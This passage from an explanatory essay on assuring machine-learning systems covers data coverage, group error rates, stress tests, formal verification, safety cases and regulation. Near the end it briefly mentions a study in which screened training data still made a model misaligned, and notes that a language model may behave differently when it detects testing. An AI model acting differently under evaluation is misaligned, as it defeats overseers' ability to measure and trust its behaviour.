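| Of these, absent from the other dataset | 1 (2%) | 8 (12%) |
| Result when a model trained here is used in the other region | Accuracy falls from 98% to 92% | No drop |

*Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) lists the eight Northern combinations that the Southern data lacked. All involve planes in images that are either dark or vary a lot in colour or brightness, so the Southern network had not been trained on planes in those conditions.

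This explanation is plausible, but it can't directly account for most of the drop. Ahamed and colleagues found fewer than 100 Northern images with a missing two-way combination, which is less than 1% of the Northern dataset. Even if the network had misclassified all of them, those errors would account for less than one point of the six-point drop. The missing combinations are better understood as a sign that the datasets differ more broadly. The example is also a single comparison, so a measure unrelated to accuracy would have had an even chance of indicating the right direction.

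Ahamed and colleagues then used the gaps to choose extra training images. They added every Northern image that contained a missing combination, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining Northern images. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly chosen Northern images. Larger combinations are more specific, so more of them are missing and the method selects more images.

| Northern images added | Accuracy with targeted images | Accuracy with random images |
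|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

Adding 395 targeted images to the training set worked better than adding 879 at random, but the added images were removed from the test set, so targeting may have made the test easier by removing the hardest images. The original network made about 847 errors on the Northern images. If all 395 targeted images were among those errors, removing them from the test would have raised the network's accuracy from 92.2% to 95.7% without any retraining. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose keeping some of the targeted images for testing.

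### Do missing combinations predict errors?

A more direct test compares a model's accuracy on images with and without missing combinations. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position in another network's summary of the image's appearance. An image counted as covered if every two-way combination of its feature values occurred among the upright digits.

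| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Test combinations missing from training | Training combinations missing from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so a developer could use missing combinations to build a demanding test set. But the network also often failed on covered images. At 90°, more than two thirds of the images were covered, and the network got only 21% of them right.

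The overall measure is less useful for predicting accuracy in deployment. The share of test combinations missing from training stayed between 5% and 10% as accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training combinations missing from the test images, rose steadily. Yet the first measure is the one that seemed to explain the California result, and the one a developer would naturally use to check whether the training data cover the conditions of use.

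Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. But the correlation disappeared when they left out the summary of each image's appearance, because the loop and ink features hardly change when a digit is rotated. Training further on uncovered images alone did not improve the network, and mixing them into a random sample made the results worse than the random sample alone. Choosing images from the same broad regions as the uncovered ones did help.

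Results on tabular data also vary. Cody and Freeman compared correctly and wrongly classified cases in six datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. They then tried to make coverage more informative with metric learning, which transforms the features so that cases from different classes lie further apart. In 18 comparisons, the best transformed features did better than the original ones in ten, about as well in five and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a dataset on grains of rice.

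Part of the difference they measured may come from group size. They counted the training combinations missing from each group of cases. An accurate classifier makes few errors, and a small group contains few combinations, so the group of errors will tend to lack more of the training combinations even if the errors are random.

### Which features to count, and how often

The digit experiment shows how much depends on the choice of features. Lanus and Freeman warn in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that coverage can mislead if a developer leaves out important features or includes irrelevant ones. To find the important features, they remove one combination of features from the training data, keeping the amount of data and everything else the same. They then train a new model and test it on cases with and without that combination. If the model does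 significantly worse on the cases with the removed combination, the features matter.

In a test on satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision (the share of detections that were right) and recall (the share of aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, and camera angle had no significant effect. The 2024 talk by Lanus and colleagues gives p-values for five features and three measures of performance, which makes 15 tests. Only landscape and hour remain significant if the threshold is lowered from 0.05 to 0.05/15, or about 0.003, to account for the number of tests.

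This method can test only features that somebody has recorded. The colours in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays were inverted, for example, and nobody would have looked for missing combinations involving that feature before noticing it. The method also needs a new model for every combination it tests, which would take a great deal of computation for a large network.

Coverage may also need to count how often each combination occurs, not just whether it occurs. One test that triggers a fault in ordinary software is enough to reveal it, but a statistical model usually needs many examples to learn from. In the cow and camel data, the background matches the animal in 900 of the 1,000 pictures. The other 100 include both cows on sand and camels on grass. Two-way coverage of animal and background is therefore 100%, but the best rule on those data still predicts the animal from the background.

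*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often each combination occurs. Its pilot study varied the imbalance, using one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms. Greater imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect. Adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect, which is to be expected if the new data have the same imbalance as the old, as with the cow and camel pictures. One dataset is too few to show how common such effects are.

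### Images with text, and language models

Researchers have since applied these methods to other kinds of data. *Publications*, from Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation, lists 2025 papers on bias in face datasets and the robustness of language models. Text is harder to handle because a user's question has no obvious list of features. The developer has to define one, and that list determines what counts as full coverage.

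*M$^3$-Test* (2026) discusses how the choice of features affects coverage for models that answer questions about pictures. Suppose a tester alters each picture in one of five ways, at one of three strengths, and does the same with each question, giving 15 versions of each. If the picture version and the question version are the only two features, full two-way coverage takes 15 × 15 = 225 tests. If the type and strength of each change count as separate features, 25 tests can be enough. Those 25 tests would miss many failures that occur only when, say, a heavily blurred picture comes with a reworded question, because such failures depend on three features (the type of picture change, its strength and the type of question change).

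*M$^3$-Test* judges a set of tests by how many failures it exposes on requests that the model handles correctly in their original form. It does so partly because earlier work on coverage inside neural networks found that tests with higher coverage did not always find more defects. *TestifAI* makes a related criticism of combinatorial methods for deep learning, which aim for varied tests but do not predict how combined changes will affect the model.

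Outsiders can measure the coverage of a test set for a large language model, but not of the model's unpublished training data. Only the developer could check, for example, which pairs of programming libraries occur together in training. Even if a pair does occur, one example might not be enough for the model to learn how the two libraries work together.

### What rules and standards require

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must take account of the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography where that matters. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that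 prevent compliance and work out how to address them. These requirements resemble Ashmore and colleagues' four properties, but the article gives no numerical test for "sufficiently representative".

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers will need to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

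ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for road vehicles. Rabe notes that it does not easily fit machine learning, and that ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a system's performance, has no explicit rules for managing datasets. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI directly, including the risk that a system performs worse in situations missing from its training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing standards as high-level guidance and proposes measurable requirements that developers could trace back to safety goals.

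Aviation has the most detailed guidance of the three. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published 72 objectives for machine-learning systems, by Rabe's count. Stefani and colleagues describe the ones that concern data. The developer must write requirements for the completeness, representativeness and traceable origin of all training, validation and test data. The data count as representative if their distribution follows the one prescribed for the system's inputs. The developer must then confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain, and EASA also expects them to cover pairs of parameters.

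EASA suggests looking for gaps in the data by dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking the data in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). With ten parameters and five divisions of each, this gives almost ten million boxes, so most will be empty in any realistic dataset. EASA's guidance does not specify a coverage measure or a sufficient value, so each developer has to propose and justify a threshold.

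## Algorithmic assurance and how it depends on data assurance

Even a dataset that covers every pair of conditions does not determine which rule a model will learn from it. Algorithmic assurance is evidence about what the trained model does and which features it relies on. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed more than 200 works from 1985 to 2021 and named the data and the algorithm as the two main pillars of AI assurance.

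People use these terms in different ways. Batarseh and colleagues define assurance broadly, as a process that runs throughout development and ensures, among other things, that a system's results are valid, fair and explainable to a layperson. Ashmore and colleagues use the word only for evidence that supports an argument for safety. "Validation" is especially confusing because in software engineering it is an independent check that a system meets its users' needs, while in machine learning it usually means the developers' own repeated scoring of a model during training. "Algorithmic assurance" also has a narrower meaning, the search for the case on which a model is furthest from the right answer.

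### Separate error rates for separate groups

The simplest evidence about a trained model is its error rate in each group of cases, such as each hospital or each kind of weather. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats measuring these rates as the main purpose of testing, because ordinary training reduces errors on common cases even when that increases errors on rare ones.

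Testing many groups takes more data per group than testing one. Passing 300 tests without an error is strong evidence of an error rate below 1% when there is only one group. But if a developer tests 20 groups that all have a true error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass all 300 tests. Running about 600 tests per group brings that chance below 5%.

These tests cover only groups that someone has thought to define. Salaudeen and colleagues found a large subset of their chest X-rays on which the usual ranking of models reversed, but even then the subset was hard to describe.

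Testing also can't establish the error rates that safety engineers want. The National Academies contrast 97% accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The 97% appears to count an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, so the gap is wider if only the first guess counts. A developer would need about three billion independent tests without an error to support a claim of one error in a billion.

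The National Academies suggest building safe systems from imperfect parts, for example by adding radar and lidar to a camera. If each sensor failed in 3% of cases and the failures were independent, the chance of six sensors all failing together would be below one in a billion. In practice, failures often coincide, because the same fog or the same unfamiliar vehicle can cause several sensors to fail at once.

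### Changing one feature at a time

A gap between two groups can have many causes. A stress test narrows them down by changing one feature of a case and keeping the rest the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. In the cow and camel example, a developer could paste each animal onto the other's background. The classifier's answers would all change if it relied on the background and all stay the same if it relied on the animal's shape.

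If changing a picture's background changes the model's answer, the background affects this model on these pictures, however well the model scores on ordinary tests. If the answer stays the same, the evidence is weaker, because the result covers only the backgrounds that the developer tried. The model may also use a feature only in combination with another. Suppose a classifier calls an animal a camel if the picture has both sand and a bright sky. If the original picture shows a cow on grass under a grey sky, changing only the ground to sand or only the sky to a bright one makes no difference, but changing both does. With 20 features, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs to test.

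The edit can also mislead, because a pasted cow has unnatural edges that might affect the model's answer. Swapping random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues also did, gives a baseline for this effect.

The results apply only to the model tested. Because of underspecification, a retrained copy can respond differently, so a developer has to repeat the tests after every retraining.

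### Searching for the worst failure

Instead of testing a fixed list of changes, a developer can use each result to choose the next test. Gopakumar, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Assurance*, proposed this as a way to find a model's worst failure. If a(x) is the right answer for input x and m(x) is the model's answer, the aim is to find the x that maximises

f(x) = (a(x) − m(x))²

Calculating f(x) is expensive because someone has to supply the right answer, so the method, Bayesian optimisation, tries to use few tests:

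1. Fit a smooth curve to the errors found so far, with an estimate of its uncertainty at every point.
2. Choose the next input where the predicted error or the uncertainty is high.
3. Get the right answer and the model's answer for that input, and update the curve.

Random testing can take far longer. If there are three adjustable conditions and the worst failures occupy a hundredth of the range of each, random tests would need about a million attempts (100³) on average to hit that region once.

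Gopakumar and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits that they had rotated and slanted. Its average error in training was 4.1%. The highest error rate on a regular grid of distortions was 5.7%, but the guided search found a distortion that turned the digits almost upside down and had an error rate of 7.1%.

A second network used the percentages of seven other elements in an aluminium alloy to predict which phases would form. Phases are the uniform parts of an alloy, and they determine its strength. The researchers checked the network against the slow commercial simulator it was meant to replace. The network's largest error on its 1,000 training mixtures, averaged over 16 phases, was 0.27. In about 200 steps, the search found a very different mixture with an error of 0.59. When the researchers searched for the largest error on any single phase, they found one of 1.05, compared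 with 0.75 in training.

The search can prove that a model fails under particular conditions, but finding no failures doesn't prove that the model is safe. The method assumes that errors change smoothly as conditions vary, and it usually misses narrow peaks. Gopakumar and colleagues consider this useful, because a broad region of failure reveals more about the cause. But if a single yellow pixel makes a classifier swap cats and dogs, that failure is a narrow peak, which the search would usually miss. The search also covers only the conditions that someone chose to vary, which for the digits were rotation and two kinds of slant.

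The worst failure may not matter in practice either, because people may never make the alloy mixture that causes it. Testing the network cannot show whether they would, since that depends on the deployment environment.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification gives a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated region. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies three brightness values by 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and labels the picture "cow" if the total is positive. For one picture the total is 1.4. If each value can change by at most ε, the total can change by at most (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. The label therefore stays "cow" for all of the infinitely many changes with ε below 0.4.

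Large networks are much harder to verify. Many of their units output zero whenever their input is negative, so a verifier may have to consider two cases for each unit whose input could be either positive or negative. With 50 such units, there could be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Good methods rule out most of these early, but the National Academies report that at the end of 2024 the networks that could be verified were still orders of magnitude smaller than leading vision models. They considered it infeasible to scale the existing methods to large language models.

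A proof also doesn't cover inputs outside its region. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so a proof about small changes to each pixel doesn't apply. The National Academies make the same point about weather, whose effects often can't be described as simple changes to pixel values.

A model's answer can be provably stable and still be wrong. A model that outputs "no pneumonia" for every patient would pass any test of stability, but it would be wrong about every patient who has pneumonia. Proving correctness would require a formal definition of, for example, a picture that contains a car, and nobody knows how to write one.

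### Finding out which features the model uses

Internal analysis examines what a model relies on. Some methods highlight the parts of an input that most affected an answer, and others identify the training examples that did. The National Academies compare both kinds of method to debuggers for data, because they can reveal spurious correlations, but note that using them takes a lot of human work. Information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions, as in the taxi model trained on shortest routes, so the best evidence that a model uses the information comes from editing the internal representation and checking whether the output changes.

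Such an edit can show that a model uses a feature, but it is much harder to show that the list of features is complete. If the top-left pixel is red in every available photograph, analysing the network's activity on those photographs may not reveal that a yellow pixel would change the answer.

### Two premises of a claim about deployment

All these methods describe a model's behaviour on some set of inputs. To conclude that the model will rarely be wrong in deployment, a developer needs two premises:

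- **Performance:** the model errs rarely on a distribution D.
- **Match:** the deployment environment matches D on whatever the model uses.

Algorithmic evidence supports the performance premise, and data evidence supports the match. The match has to include the right answers as well as the inputs. Whether a model is wrong about a case depends only on the features it uses and the correct answer. So if every combination of those features and the correct answer is as common in deployment as in D, the error rate is the same in both, whatever else has changed. If the frequencies differ, the error rate can change by at most half the sum of the differences. (Aaronson and colleagues' sparsity theorem also requires a match only on the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses.)

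In the cow and camel example, the frequencies for the background are:

| | Training region | Deployment region |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 5% |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 45% |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 45% |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 5% |

Each frequency changes by 40 points, and half the sum of these changes is 80 points. The background rule's error rises by the same amount, from 10% to 90%. The relation between shape and animal is the same in both regions, so the shape rule's error stays at 25%. The same training data are therefore representative of the deployment region for the model that uses shape, but not for the one that uses background. If data differ from the conditions of use in any respect, judging whether they are representative enough requires knowing which features the model uses.

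Developers cannot check every way in which the training data might differ from the deployment environment. One frame of high-definition video contains about 6.2 million values, and no dataset is large enough to compare how often all their combinations occur. Developers can compare a handful of features, but they first need algorithmic evidence to know which ones matter. The algorithmic methods in turn work best when someone already suspects a particular feature, and that suspicion often comes from studying the data.

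Developers therefore alternate between data assurance and algorithmic assurance. A developer lists the features that might matter, checks the data for them, trains a model, tests which features it uses, and compares those features with the conditions of use. If they don't match, the developer collects more data or changes the training. A retrained model may use different features, so the developer can't rely on the old list and has to test again.

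Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study followed part of this cycle. It tested whether a network could identify the hospital, then used new training sets to change how well the hospital predicted pneumonia.

### Good and bad data, good and bad rules

The two premises can fail separately. Suppose a developer tests a shape rule and a background rule on pictures from either the training region or the region where the model will be used.

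| Source of test pictures | Rule | Test accuracy | Accuracy in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of use | Shape | 75% | 75% | The test supports the claim |
| Region of use | Background | 10% | 10% | The test exposes the fault |
| Training region | Shape | 75% | 75% | The claim is true, but the test doesn't establish it |
| Training region | Background | 90% | 10% | The test supports a false claim |

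If the pictures are unrepresentative, the developer would probably pick the background rule, the worst option, because it has the highest score. The shape rule would work, but the test can't show that its 75% score is reliable and the background rule's 90% is not.

Testing on representative pictures exposes a bad rule only if it fails often enough to noticeably lower the score. Suppose 1% of pictures in deployment come from the region where the background misleads. The background rule is then right 89.2% of the time overall and beats the shape rule by 14 points, but it fails on 90% of pictures from that region. Testing that region separately would reveal the failure, as would swapping the backgrounds.

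### Better accuracy or better coverage?

A developer with limited time may have to choose between improving the model on familiar cases and extending the data to unfamiliar ones. Let u be the share of deployment cases that the evidence doesn't cover, and e the highest error rate on the rest. If the model could be wrong on every uncovered case, the total error is at most

(1 − u)e + u = e + u − eu

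| | Error on covered cases | Uncovered share | Highest possible total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| Halve the known error | 0.5% | 5% | 5.475% |
| Halve the uncovered share | 1% | 2.5% | 3.475% |

Halving the uncovered share lowers the limit about five times as much as halving the known error. Even if the model never erred on covered cases, the limit would still be 5%. The formula is symmetric in e and u, so halving the larger one always lowers the limit more. If the known error were 5% and the uncovered share 1%, the developer should instead improve the model first.

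A third option is to stop the model from answering unfamiliar cases. If a detector passed 80% of the uncovered cases to a person, the model's own errors would be at most 0.95% + 1% = 1.95% of all cases. This figure excludes the person's mistakes and the burden of false alarms.

Both inputs to the formula need separate evidence. If the developer estimates from 400 deployment cases that 5% are uncovered, the true share could easily be 7%, which would raise the limit to about 8%. The developer also needs to show that error on covered cases is low, because a model can perform poorly on a combination of features even when the training data contains it, as happened with Cody and colleagues' rotated digits.

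### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case to argue that a system is safe. It starts from a claim about a particular system in a particular setting and breaks that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. It also states the assumptions on which the argument depends. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS for building such a case around a machine learning model. It has six stages:

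1. Define the model's role, its setting and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Translate these into requirements that developers can measure.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Check it on the final hardware and plan how to monitor it.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has to recognise stop signs. One safety requirement is that it detects them in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of a sign. Others limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres. In the second stage, these requirements become a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model has to reach that score in every listed condition of rain, fog, light, obstruction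 and sign damage.

If the team measures the 95% as an average over all signs, a detector could pass while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where it appears, and the car would drive through that junction without stopping. The developer therefore has to show that meeting the score satisfies the original requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise measures among the open questions.

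The data stage uses the four properties from Ashmore and colleagues' survey. In the example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in the UK, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. The listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations, and the data have to include every one that can occur.

The verification team deliberately collects difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. This is a good way to find faults, but the error rate on such a set does not estimate the error rate on the road, because hard cases are over-represented.

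The fog example combines evidence about how much fog the model can tolerate with evidence about how much fog is usual in the deployment environment. A verification tool adds simulated fog to the test images and finds the level at which the score drops below 0.90, which in the illustration is 0.5 on the tool's scale. If fog on the car's routes stays below that level, the requirement holds. The argument also depends on the simulated fog resembling real fog and the test images resembling what the car's camera will record.

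Later changes can invalidate earlier evidence. The car's computer may store the model's parameters less precisely than the developers' machines did, so the team repeats the tests on the final hardware. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, use in clinics revealed an unforeseen hazard. The system could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers returned to the first stage's hazard analysis.

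Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts. These applications suggest that people can use the method, but they barely show that it makes systems safer, and Paterson and colleagues were still running case studies of its effectiveness. AMLAS is intended mainly for supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and the paper excludes large language models. Even when a safety case makes a weak assumption visible, someone still has to notice that it is weak.

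### What the National Academies found

The National Academies convened a committee on machine learning in systems whose failure can cause physical harm. Its report came out in October 2025 and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It covers cars, medical robots and power grids rather than chatbots.

The committee found that machine learning components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use. Their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events, and developers can't guarantee that a component will work equally well in all the conditions where it may be used. The committee wants developers to specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, and to test whether the component has learned spurious correlations. It also found that both tasks need better tools.

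The committee's most important finding about the match between data and deployment is that some of the necessary assumptions can't be checked before deployment. Suppose a developer keeps some unusual objects out of training and measures how many of them a detector flags as new. The result is a good estimate for future objects only if they resemble the ones held back, which nobody can check until the future objects appear. The committee therefore recommends that developers continually detect new kinds of cases, collect data on them and retrain the system.

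The committee suggests that several teams write the data requirements independently to reduce blind spots before deployment. Close agreement between the teams would be a good sign, though teams with the same training could easily overlook the same thing. The committee also wants a separate team to collect the verification data.

The National Academies argue that manufacturers should show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to learn from accidents. This may seem to conflict with the finding that some assumptions cannot be checked in advance. A limited release would ease the conflict, since it could test some of those assumptions while exposing few people to the risk.

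### Whether one kind of evidence could be enough

Good data are arguably sufficient for assurance. A learned component's only written specification is its data, so getting the data right looks like getting the specification right. If the test cases are a random sample from the deployment environment and that environment doesn't change, a held-out test bounds the average error, even if we don't know how the model works.

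But this argument depends on the test as well as the data, and it covers only average performance. Training on good data can still produce any of several equally accurate models, which may behave differently on rare cases or when conditions change. Checking the data for known problems doesn't solve this either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026), an Anthropic stress test on a small research model, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

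A model that works in the conditions of use works there however its developers collected the training data. This partly supports the view that a developer can ignore the training data and simply test the finished model, but the tests need data too. Someone has to show that the test cases represent the conditions of use, which is the same task that data assurance sets for the training data. A trial in the place of use, like the Swedish mammography trial, avoids most of this work because its cases come from the deployment environment, but its result doesn't automatically carry over to another country or a new scanner.

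Thorough testing on a fresh sample from the place of use is enough to support a modest claim, such as a low average error in one hospital over the next few months. A claim about a new hospital or a rare emergency needs more support, because the developer can't sample those cases in advance. For these claims, the developer has to show which features the model uses and give reasons to expect them to stay reliable.

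Outsiders who assess a large language model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to rely on tests, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The developer has access to the data, the model and samples of real use, and could compare all three.
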